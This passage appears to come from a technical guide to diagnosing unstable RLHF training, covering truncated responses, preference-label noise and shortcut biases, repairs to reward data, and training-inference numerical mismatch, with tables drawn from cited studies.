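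Giving every response that lacks an EOS token the same low reward, as in the EOS trick described earlier, is therefore the safer default for a chat model. This suited the summarisation runs by Huang and colleagues, because a summary that doesn't fit in 53 tokens has failed, but they didn't compare it with masking.

The length limit users will face can help decide when to make an exception. If the finished product also stops at 1,000 tokens, an answer cut off there is no use to the user, however well it began, and the low reward is appropriate. If the product allows 4,000 tokens and training stops at 1,000 only to save computing time, the same answer might have been excellent if allowed to finish. The best solution is then to raise the training limit, and masking the answer after computing the group statistics is a reasonable substitute.

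In Run B, the invented example, the truncation rate rose from 5% to 31% while finished responses stayed the same length. Masking the truncated responses would hide the symptom, because the policy would no longer lose reward for failing to stop. The run should go back to its step-200 checkpoint while the team checks the EOS handling.

After any change to the truncation rule, average training reward can't be compared with earlier values. Accuracy or judge ratings among finished responses can also mislead. They improved in the Skywork run that masked first, even though the policy was finishing fewer responses. A better test is to run a fixed set of prompts at the length limit users will have and count every unfinished response as a loss.

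## Auditing the preference data

If updates are stable and responses end properly, but the judge's ratings fall while the reward rises, the preference pairs are the next thing to examine. The few dozen pairs read before the first rerun should have revealed any obvious faults. In a full audit, the team estimates how many labels are wrong, checks whether the errors consistently favour the same kind of response, and tests whether the responses in the pairs still resemble what the policy writes.

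### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose annotators flip each label by accident with probability e. If people really prefer the better response with probability p, the data will show it as chosen with probability

(1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p)

With e = 25%, a true preference of 0.9 appears in the data as 0.7. The reward model fits its score gap to the log-odds, so the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85.

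| True preference | Preference in the data | Gap from clean labels | Gap from noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 4.60 | 1.07 |

The better response still scores higher in every row, and would for any e below 50%. But random flips shrink large score differences more than small ones. A serious fault (bottom row) lowers the score as much as 11 minor ones (top row) with clean labels, but only as much as five with noisy labels. The policy can therefore more easily make up for a dangerous answer with small improvements in style.

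Smaller gaps also act like a higher β. After a successful clean-up the gaps widen again, and the old β may be too weak.

An error that annotators share changes what the reward model rewards. Suppose annotators choose a flattering response over an equally good plain one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a bonus of 0.41 points for flattery, and collecting more labels only makes its estimate of that bonus more precise. At β = 0.05, the bonus multiplies the reference model's odds of flattery by about 3,300.

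Annotators' shared errors could come from working conditions as well as taste. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may shift many annotators' choices in the same direction. Checks based on agreement between annotators would miss this shift because the affected annotators would agree with one another. They outline a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measured effect so far.

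### Mechanical checks

A short script can do most of these checks in an afternoon. They come first because one bug can reverse more labels than a careless annotator could.

- Look for swapped columns in each data source. A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs elsewhere will be right on about 30% of pairs from a source with reversed labels. If the swap affects the whole dataset, validation accuracy looks normal, so someone has to read 20 pairs with an obvious answer.
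- Compare the labels of duplicate pairs before removing the extra copies. Opposite labels on the same pair are free evidence of how often annotators disagree.
- Remove pairs with identical responses, which teach nothing. Inspect empty responses too, because a chosen one teaches the reward model to favour silence.
- Keep all pairs from one prompt or conversation on the same side of the training and validation split, as *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research textbook, recommends. Four ranked responses to a prompt make six pairs. With a random 10% validation split, nearly every validation pair would have a close relative in the training data, and accuracy would partly measure memory.
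- Record whether each label came from a person or a model, since a model's mistakes tend to be more uniform.

Pairs that lost their endings to a length limit, as described in the previous section, also belong in this pass.

### Reading a random sample

The next step is to read 200 pairs drawn at random. The reader should see the two responses in random order, without the original label, and should be able to answer "can't tell". If 40 of the 200 labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of

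√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 5.5 points, so the true rate probably lies between 14.5% and 25.5%. Halving the margin would require 800 pairs.

Readers make mistakes too. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the reader misjudges 10% of pairs, the reader will disagree with 26% of the labels. Two people should therefore read each pair and discuss the ones they disagree on. They should count the "can't tell" pairs separately, because the labels on those pairs are guesses and can't be corrected.

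A sample of 200 pairs gives a usable overall rate, but not a reliable rate for any one annotator or topic. With 20 pairs from one annotator, the margin of error is 18 percentage points.

### Accuracy by annotator and batch

A reward model's accuracy on different batches can show which ones to inspect more closely, but low accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are bad. Huang and colleagues break down the accuracy of their summarisation reward models by validation batch.

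| Batch | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| 13 | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |

The smallest model does about as well as chance on batch 11, but the largest does much better, so the labels must contain a real pattern that the small model failed to learn. The batches may also differ in difficulty. The validation data has 241 different pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in the training data, so some batches probably contain unfamiliar kinds of summary. A batch on which models of every size do badly is a better candidate for rereading.

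The same data shows the risk of filtering on a field without checking what it means. Annotators gave each choice a number from 1 to 9, which Huang and colleagues treat as confidence. To their surprise, the largest model was right on 79.5% of the pairs marked 1 and 76.5% of those marked 9, but on only about 58% of those marked 4 or 6. Both ends of the scale may have meant certainty, with 1 marking a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other. If so, a filter that removed "low-confidence" pairs would delete some of the clearest labels.

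To compare annotators fairly, the team can mix the same 50 pairs with known answers into everyone's work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such calibration tasks, along with periodic audits, to catch annotators whose standards drift. An annotator who is usually right on 80% of pairs will often score anywhere from 69% to 91% on a set of 50. Among 40 equally good annotators, one will probably fall below that range by luck, so a single bad score is a reason to test again.

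### Searching for suspect labels

Reading every pair is too expensive for most teams, so they need a way to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Much of the research uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 pairs of chat responses that people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

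GPT-4 labelled the validation pairs independently. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. In one pair near zero, a user asked for help with a running routine, and the two responses were nearly identical clarifying questions.

The researchers then sorted the training pairs by average gap and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths made the pairs useful. The next two tenths gave about 50% accuracy, while the remaining pairs helped. Training only on the tenth with the largest gaps did not work best, because the model quickly learned superficial patterns from these easy pairs.

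Their PPO runs link label errors to unstable training. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with no KL penalty, to expose the differences between reward models. With the ordinary reward model, KL rose rapidly and erratically late in training. With three reward models trained on data in which the suspect labels had been flipped or softened, KL rose steadily and perplexity fluctuated less. GPT-4 also judged the resulting policies clearly more harmless, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. A late, erratic rise in KL can come from label errors, although lowering the learning rate is quicker to try than checking the labels.

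If most annotators share a bias, all ten models will learn it from their shared training data and vote against the correct labels. Filtering with a single model is even riskier. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found that a reward model choosing its own training pairs tends to keep those that fit its existing mistakes. Having two models choose pairs for each other worked better.

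#### Comparing each pair with its neighbours

A newer method looks for pairs whose labels conflict with those of similar prompts. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, applied it to HH-RLHF in four steps:

1. Find the 15 most similar prompts for each pair.
2. Ask a 9-billion-parameter model which of the two responses people preferred, first with no example and then with each neighbour and its label as an example. Record how much each neighbour changes the probability of the recorded label.
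3. Average these changes, compare the result with the averages of nearby pairs, and flag unusually low and unusually high values.
4. Show each flagged pair, together with the neighbour that contradicts it most, to a stronger model, which decides whether either label is wrong.

A low value means that consistent neighbours make the label look less plausible. A high value usually means that the label looks very implausible without the examples and still somewhat implausible with them.

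The researchers flagged 8,500 pairs, about 5% of the dataset. The stronger model found faulty labels in 32.4% of them, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs. Scoring the whole dataset took less than ten GPU-hours.

The faulty pairs also differed from the clean ones during training. Song and colleagues examined a DPO model at step 100, when its losses on the two groups were still nearly identical, and calculated how the model's change over the next 500 steps would affect each pair. That change worked against 56.7% of the faulty pairs but only 37.0% of the clean ones. Later, the model chose the recorded answer on 41% of the faulty pairs and 71% of the clean ones, so it was learning the opposite of many faulty labels from the rest of the data.

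Retraining on repaired data brought a modest gain.

| Training data | Accuracy on the original test set |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% |
| Confirmed faults deleted | 68.76% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, with no second check | 68.79% |
| Reversed labels flipped, other confirmed faults deleted | 68.96% |

The repair gained 0.5 to 0.6 points, depending on whether the researchers also corrected the test set. The gain was small partly because the search found only 3,873 faulty pairs, about a sixth of all the faulty pairs if 14.9% of the dataset is faulty. On 142 test pairs with reversed labels, the best gain was 3.5 points, or five pairs. Each row comes from one full training run, although five shorter continuations of the repaired and unchanged runs showed a difference in the same direction. These were DPO runs, so they don't show whether the repair would stabilise PPO.

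Song and colleagues also confirmed 191 errors in the test set. Three aligned models disagreed with the official label on 73–83% of these errors, compared with about 37% of the whole set. However, three stronger models acting as arbitrators reached the same verdict on only 48% of the flagged test pairs, so people should check at least a sample of the pairs that an automatic search flags as errors.

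### Testing for shortcuts

Checking labels one at a time can miss a bias across many labels toward a surface feature, because each label looks reasonable by itself. The best-known example is length, discussed earlier as a reason responses grow. Auditors can test for a bias like this by changing only the suspected feature of a response and checking whether the preference changes.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models scored the two versions, and three people compared them.

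The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons on average, and in more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose it at roughly the same rate, and a strong preference for a feature is a fault only if people don't share it.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, but the reward models learned a much stronger preference from this slight imbalance. Counting how often each feature appears in chosen and rejected responses is therefore a useful first screen, but even a mild imbalance is worth checking with the rewriting test.

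They repaired this by adding counterexamples. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and kept the original choice. Further training on these pairs cut disagreement with people by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and agreement with the user, because the original models did not favour these features too strongly and the new pairs overcorrected them. With 100 test queries per feature, changes that small could also be chance. It makes sense to add counterexamples only for a shortcut that the test has confirmed.

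### How much does label noise matter?

Estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF range from 15% to 39%, depending on the method.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Stronger model checks random pairs (Song and colleagues) | 14.9% |
| Ten reward models vote (Wang and colleagues) | About 25% |
| Automatic noise detector (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0% |

The highest figure comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They counted 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs, which suggests that they judged each response separately. That method could flag a correct label when the chosen response is only the better of two bad ones. The same detector flagged 47.8% of SHP, a dataset of human preferences, but only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A sample of the team's own data, read by hand, is more trustworthy than any of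 these figures.

There is also evidence that reward models keep most of their accuracy when labels are noisy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the damage, because random guessing is right half the time. For example, a fall from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps 90% of the accuracy but loses about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

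Flipped labels may reduce a reward model's accuracy more when the original dataset is cleaner. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork, a carefully curated dataset, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 69.4% with 20% of labels flipped and to 60.6% with 40% flipped. When they trained on HH-RLHF instead, accuracy was only 66.5% with no labels flipped and fell to 64.4% with 40% flipped.

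#### Is accuracy the right measure?

A reward model can keep its accuracy while its scores become much less informative, because accuracy measures only which response scores higher, but the size of the gap also affects the policy. Shen and colleagues found that the reward models' probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased, as the arithmetic above predicts.

Errors in the validation set also distort measured accuracy. If 20% of validation labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 80%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary reward model did best on the original validation labels because it had learned to reproduce their errors. Against GPT-4's labels, its accuracy fluctuated, and the corrected models did better overall.

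The most direct evidence comes from training policies. Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted preference pairs by how the reward model's loss on each pair changed during training. They then trained reward models on each group, trained policies against them with PPO, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with reference answers.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: win / lose | Harmlessness: win / lose |
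|---|---|---|
| Consistently low loss | 41% / 22% | 64% / 18% |
| Full dataset | 32% / 25% | 40% / 21% |
| High loss, usually wrong | 20% / 30% | 34% / 20% |
| Fluctuating loss, near chance | 25% / 47% | 23% / 18% |

A selected subset beat the full dataset on both measures. For helpfulness, pairs whose loss fluctuated did more harm than pairs that appeared mislabelled, so near-ties are worth checking for as well as labelling errors.

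In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO on a small model to measure how much wrong preference labels reduce win rate. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A stronger KL penalty didn't help, which is one more reason not to rely on β when the labels are at fault. All three kinds of simulated error were random deviations from a correct score, so the experiment doesn't cover biases that annotators share.

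Runs with verifiable rewards are no less sensitive to label noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of noise, and measurable drops in performance when 20–30% of labels are wrong.

Best-of-16 sampling takes little compute and compares reward models by their effect on responses. The SFT model generates 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, each reward model scores them, and the independent judge compares the highest-scoring answers. Picking the best of 16 gives a KL divergence from the SFT model of at most about 1.8 nats, so a short PPO run is still necessary to see how the reward model behaves further away.

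### Old pairs and new responses

Even correct labels can lead to unreliable rewards if the policy no longer writes responses like the ones that were labelled. Annotators usually compare responses from the SFT model or other early models. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike any it was trained on. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model was then worse at telling apart responses to the same prompt.

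MetaRM is a remedy that needs no new labels. Each step of reward-model training first shifts the parameters temporarily to spread out the scores of fresh responses from the current policy. It then computes the usual loss on the old pairs with the shifted parameters and uses the result to update the original ones. In the experiments, this training alternated with PPO for several rounds. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy to the SFT model in 44% of comparisons after one round, 69% after three and 64% after four. On summarisation, the policy's win rate peaked after four rounds.

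The eventual decline makes sense, because the method spreads scores apart without adding information about which response is better. Fresh labels provide that information. To check whether a run needs them, the team can take 200 prompts, generate two responses to each with the current policy, and have people choose between them. If the reward model agrees with people on 70% of old validation pairs but only 55% of these, the 15-point gap is well outside the 7-point margin of error. In that case, the old pairs are out of date, and cleaning them further won't help much.

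The reward model should be trained on both old and new pairs. If it is trained only on the latest responses, it may stop penalising earlier, cruder faults, and the policy could start producing them again.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends mainly on how reliable the search for errors is.

| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the label | Most flagged labels are wrong | Reversing correct labels |
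| Drop the pair | Neither response is clearly better, or both are faulty | Losing rare prompts and real disagreement |
| Smooth the label | Errors are likely but hard to identify | Score gaps shrink further |
| Correct the loss for a known error rate | Errors are random and about equally common everywhere | A wrong rate makes the correction harmful |
| Relabel the pair | Flagged pairs are few enough for people to read | Annotators may share the same bias |

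Flipping the flagged labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. In Song and colleagues' search, 32.4% of the flagged pairs were faulty, so flipping them all would have raised their error rate to about 68%. GPT-4 disagreed with 83.6% of the labels in Wang and colleagues' lowest group, which makes flipping reasonable there. Dropping the flagged pairs is safer but wastes good data. In the Song experiment, deleting them all meant discarding 4,969 pairs that the second check had cleared.

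Label smoothing replaces a 100% label with, say, 90% for the chosen response and 10% for the rejected one. This keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident about any single pair, because the reward gap that minimises the loss can't exceed 2.20. Smoothing doesn't undo random noise. In the opening example, flipping 25% of the labels made a preference of 0.9 look like 0.7, and smoothing every label by 10% would lower that to 0.66. Wang and colleagues therefore smoothed only the suspect labels.

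A corrected loss tries to reverse the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, and the same formula works for a reward model:

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) · loss(label as recorded) − e · loss(label flipped) ] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 25%, the recorded label has a weight of 1.5 and the flipped label −0.5. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the unflipped labels. For any single pair, however, it keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so a model that trains too long can push its scores to extremes. In Zhang, Jing and colleagues' comparison, both smoothing and this correction raised average accuracy by about 2 points with 20% of labels flipped, but neither beat ordinary training with 40% flipped.

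One error rate rarely fits every pair. In an example from *CleanRM* (2026), a later paper by Pan, Yang and colleagues, a user asks to move a meeting to 10 a.m., and one of the two responses says 2 p.m. Almost every annotator will label that pair correctly, but annotators will disagree when the choice is between practical advice and sympathy. *CleanRM* uses a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate a separate error rate for each response. Without such a set, it is better to relabel the doubtful pairs than to apply one correction to everything.

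Relabelling works well against independent mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. Relabelling does not correct a bias the annotators share, and clearer instructions or counterexamples work better for that.

#### What not to delete

Rare prompts can look like errors because they have no close neighbours to support their labels. Song and colleagues exempted the most isolated 1.5% from deletion. This left only 39 confirmed faults in the data, so the exemption did little harm. A simpler precaution is to count pairs by topic and language before and after cleaning, and to restore any group that has shrunk much more than the rest.

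Real disagreement is harder to recognise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend showing annotators the same item again later, with different wording or in a different order. Someone who answers at random will often change their answer, while someone with a settled view will usually repeat it. If two annotators repeat opposite answers, deleting that item removes a real difference in values from the data.

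Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also shift the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers had leaned in one direction, so removing them changed what a model would learn as well as reducing noise.

A consistency check can miss annotators who interpret the criteria differently, since one may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean supportive. Asking them to explain ten of their choices should reveal the difference. The team can then define the term or collect separate labels for each meaning. If annotators still split 60 to 40 on a pair, training on that proportion gives a small score gap of 0.41, which represents the disagreement better than assigning a confident label or deleting the pair.

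### Returning to the run

Keeping the original data and recording every change lets the team undo a repair that makes things worse. The corrected validation set should also be a separate copy, since accuracy on it can't be compared with earlier figures.

β and the penalty for missing EOS tokens need recalculating for the new reward model. The policy should restart from the SFT model, because a later checkpoint has learned to exploit the old scores. If the budget allows, a second run with the old reward model, its scores rescaled to match the new model's spread, shows whether an improvement came from the new labels or the change in scale. The repair has worked if the judge prefers the new policy at equal KL, including on the rare and difficult prompts.

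## Why changes to the algorithm, software or architecture come last

Switching to another algorithm or starting again with a different model after several failed reruns usually takes more work than the remedies covered so far, and it can make the cause of the failures harder to find.

Changing the learning rate or the KL coefficient β leaves the SFT model and the reward model unchanged, so the team can still compare new runs with earlier ones. A new architecture needs its own SFT, which also produces a new reference model, so KL figures from earlier runs are no longer comparable. The existing reward model can still score the new policy's text, but it learned from other models' responses, so the team has to check its accuracy again. If the new run is stable, the team can't tell whether the architecture, the new SFT or the accidental removal of a bug made the difference. If the preference data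 was at fault, the problem will probably return, because the new policy can learn to exploit the same faulty scores.

### An invented comparison of costs

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 reinforcement learning steps take 500 GPU-hours and a full run is 400 steps. The last column gives the share of all failed runs that each troubleshooting step would fix.

| Step | GPU-hours | Staff days | Failures cured |
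|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect response endings, labels and logs | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| Halve the learning rate, alongside an unchanged copy | 1,000 | 1 | 30% |
| Double β | 500 | 1 | 10% |
| Change the length or truncation rule | 500 | 2 | 10% |
| Audit the data, retrain the reward model and restart | 2,500 | 15 | 20% |
| All five steps | 4,510 | 20 | 90% |

Changing the model might take 300 GPU-hours for SFT, 200 for a reward model trained on fresh pairs, 2,000 for four short runs to find good settings and 2,000 for the full run. That makes 4,500 GPU-hours, plus perhaps 40 staff days.

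The first route takes much less compute and staff time on average because the team stops as soon as something works. For example, only 30% of failures reach the data audit. The route averages about 2,000 GPU-hours and 8 staff days, or 2,500 GPU-hours and 12 staff days including the 10% of cases that need a new model anyway.

This advantage depends on the last column. If a test has already traced the fault to the software, the other remedies are unlikely to work, and trying them all first could waste 4,500 GPU-hours.

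### How far simple settings can go

*JustRL* (He et al.) offers some evidence for keeping the algorithm simple. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 4,380 steps without changing any settings. It used standard GRPO with a constant learning rate of 1e-6, eight responses to each of 256 problems per batch, and no KL penalty. The only addition was a higher upper clipping limit on probability ratios, 1.28 instead of 1.2.

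In *JustRL*, reward rose steadily, and average accuracy on nine benchmarks went from 37.7% to 54.9%. ProRL-V2, a model trained from the same starting point in nine stages with changing settings, reached 53.1% using about twice as much compute. The same *JustRL* settings also worked on a second 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Plausible improvements made the results worse. Besides the length penalty discussed earlier, the team tried a more lenient answer checker to avoid marking correct answers wrong. With both changes, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 45%, 5 points lower than with the length penalty alone.

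He and colleagues lacked the computing power for extensive controlled comparisons, and they say they can't isolate which added techniques cause instability and which cure it. They also suggest that extra techniques may help when rewards are noisier, as they are in RLHF. They never varied the architecture. *JustRL* therefore supports starting with a simple baseline, but it is weak evidence that an RLHF run will never need more.

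### When the software is at fault

The best counterexample to leaving software until last is training-inference mismatch. For each token in a rollout, the mismatch is

δ = log(probability in the training program) − log(probability in the generation program)

with the same model weights in both. It should be zero. In practice the two programs often use different code for the same operation, and even identical code may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example from a 4-bit number format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

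*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the effect with VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, in addition to the 30-billion-parameter comparison described earlier. The average mismatch with ordinary software was small, but for some tokens δ came close to 1, meaning one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

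With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With ordinary software, it fell whichever program supplied the old probability in the ratio ρ. When the training program recalculated that probability, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the software used the generation program's value, reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also remained stable with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

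Recalculating the old probabilities also hides the mismatch from the usual logs. Both probabilities in the ratio then come from the training program, so the ratio equals 1 before the first update however large the mismatch is. KL estimates based on that ratio stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while reward was already falling. Teams whose software does this recalculation therefore need to log δ separately.

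### Why small differences build up

Tiny rounding differences can ruin reinforcement learning, even though SFT works with text from a completely different model. To explain why, Marek and Ryabinin start with a run in which every response earns a reward of 1. No response is better than another, so the policy should learn nothing on average.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, A and B. The training program gives each 50%, but the generation program gives A 60%. Sampling A pushes its logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) up by 0.5, and sampling B pushes it down by 0.5. With a 50–50 split the pushes cancel. With a 60–40 split the average push is

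0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1

The policy therefore moves towards A for no good reason. The new weights then go to the generation program, which may again overstate A, and the error accumulates. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. SFT has no such feedback loop because its target text stays fixed.

For any reward, the expected update at a given point in a response splits into two parts:

average reward × average push + covariance of reward and push

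The first part is drift, and only the second contains information about which tokens led to better rewards. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected reward rises or falls depending on the tokens already written. A perfect value model would cancel the drift on average by subtracting the expected reward at each token. A well-trained value model may therefore protect PPO somewhat from drift in RLHF, although Marek and Ryabinin didn't test this.

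### Reducing or correcting the mismatch

**Computing the output layer more precisely** is a relatively small change. This layer produces the logits, which the model turns into probabilities by taking exponentials, and that magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in one logit changes that token's odds by about 10%. When Khatri and colleagues computed the layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, the estimated final pass rate of their basic recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The change made little difference in their full 8-billion-parameter recipe but helped again with the larger Scout model. Tang and colleagues used 32-bit precision for both the output layer and the softmax in the attention layers, which also takes exponentials, and report that the two changes eliminated sudden spikes in the loss.

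**FP16** rounds numbers about eight times more finely than BF16 but covers a much smaller range, so very large values can overflow. FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. In the experiments described under the learning rate, a falling learning rate prevented collapse, but FP16 didn't.

A further step is to use **deterministic kernels**. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. VeXact combines such kernels with the same model code in both programs. These kernels take more engineering and usually run more slowly, so they may be most useful in a short diagnostic run. If matching the software removes the instability, the team has found the cause and can look for a simpler or faster correction.

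**Importance sampling** leaves the mismatch in place and gives each token's update a weight of

training program's probability / generation program's probability

This is exact on average if the weights cover the whole response, but a few rare tokens can get very large weights. Truncated importance sampling caps large weights, and masked importance sampling drops tokens whose weights fall outside a set range. The table uses a cap of 2 and a range of 0.5 to 5, as in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments.

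| Training probability | Generation probability | Exact weight | Truncated | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6% | 1% | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Truncating the weight looks like a better first choice than masking. In Tang and colleagues' runs with a 104-billion-parameter model, training without a correction collapsed within about 800 steps, and masking delayed the collapse to about step 2,700. Training stayed stable when the weight had the training program's probability in the numerator and was capped at 5. Marek and Ryabinin also saw masking fail late in training with a 30-billion-parameter model, while truncation kept training stable.

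In the VeXact experiments, the best correction capped token weights at 2 and discarded whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch. It came close to the matched run. But the discarded responses may have been useful, and without a matched run for comparison, the threshold for discarding them is largely guesswork.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks. Different parameters then process the token, and its probability may change by far more than the rounding difference itself. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so rounding can't change which ones it uses.

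Routing replay records which experts the router chose during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. This removes routing mismatches but leaves ordinary rounding differences.

GSPO instead uses a sequence-level ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a single bad token has less influence. In a 1,000-token response where one token has a ratio of 3 and the rest have 1, the mean is 1.0011. This is outside GSPO's default clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, so if the response has a positive advantage, that one token could still exclude the whole response from the update.

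The evidence on GSPO is mixed. It reached a higher estimated final pass rate than DAPO in Khatri and colleagues' early comparisons. But Scout's GSPO run diverged, and restarting it didn't help. With their full recipe, which uses the CISPO loss, Scout trained stably for about 7,100 steps. This is a strong reason to try another loss before giving up on an architecture.

Mixture-of-experts models don't always need special treatment either. Marek and Ryabinin trained one with 30 billion parameters for 800 steps, using an 8-bit generation program without routing replay or mismatch correction, and it stayed stable. Their sequences had at most 1,024 tokens, while responses in the VeXact run that collapsed had up to 20,480. This is encouraging for chat models with short answers, but they expect mild mismatch to cause trouble eventually in longer runs.

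### New loss functions

Two loss functions proposed in 2026 are designed to remove a source of instability instead of limiting its effects. Both have promising results, but neither comparison with older methods shows that a well-tuned one would have failed.

#### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's score centering calculates the average push under the generation program's probabilities and subtracts it from each token's push. In the example with A and B, it subtracts the unwanted 0.1. The method requires the generation program's probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position, and it increased running time by less than 1% in their software.

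They tested it on the 30-billion-parameter model by storing the generation program's numbers at lower and lower precision. The middle row uses 4-bit precision for the cache of earlier tokens. The last row uses a cruder 4-bit format for that cache and 8-bit integers elsewhere.

| Generation precision | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Stable, 58% | Similar | Similar |
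| 8-bit with a 4-bit cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| Cruder 8-bit and 4-bit formats | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The percentages are accuracy on the training problems. Score centering has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the mismatch is deliberately severe. When the generation program instead used weights up to 64 updates old, combining score centering with importance sampling worked best.

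The competing methods ran at the default settings of their original papers or of the verl library. All of them used the same learning rate, and the researchers left out parts of some methods to isolate each correction. That makes the mechanism easier to study, but it doesn't show how the complete methods would perform after careful tuning. For ordinary levels of mismatch, truncated importance sampling seems just as good.

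#### Logits convexity

The evidence in *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) is closer to RLHF, because most of its experiments use a reward model trained on preference pairs. The paper starts from a weakness in PPO's loss. When a token has a negative advantage, the gradient on its logit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. If p starts at 90%, this product is 0.09, and it rises to 0.20 by the time p falls to 72%, where clipping stops the update. The gradient therefore more than doubles as the policy lowers the token's probability, when it should shrink.

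The proposed alternative, logits convex optimisation (LCO), first calculates a target for each next-token distribution:

target ∝ old probability × exp(advantage/β)

Here β limits movement away from the policy that generated the batch, not from the SFT model. Training then moves the policy towards the target. In the LCO-KLD version, the gradient on each logit is the policy's probability minus the target probability, so it approaches zero as the two get closer. The loss is convex in the logits, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

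In the paper's mathematics experiment, PPO's gradients began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps and its accuracy fell, while LCO-KLD remained stable. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by a GPT-4o model, win rates adjusted for response length varied by model.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | LCO-KLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.2% | 26.4% | 32.9% |
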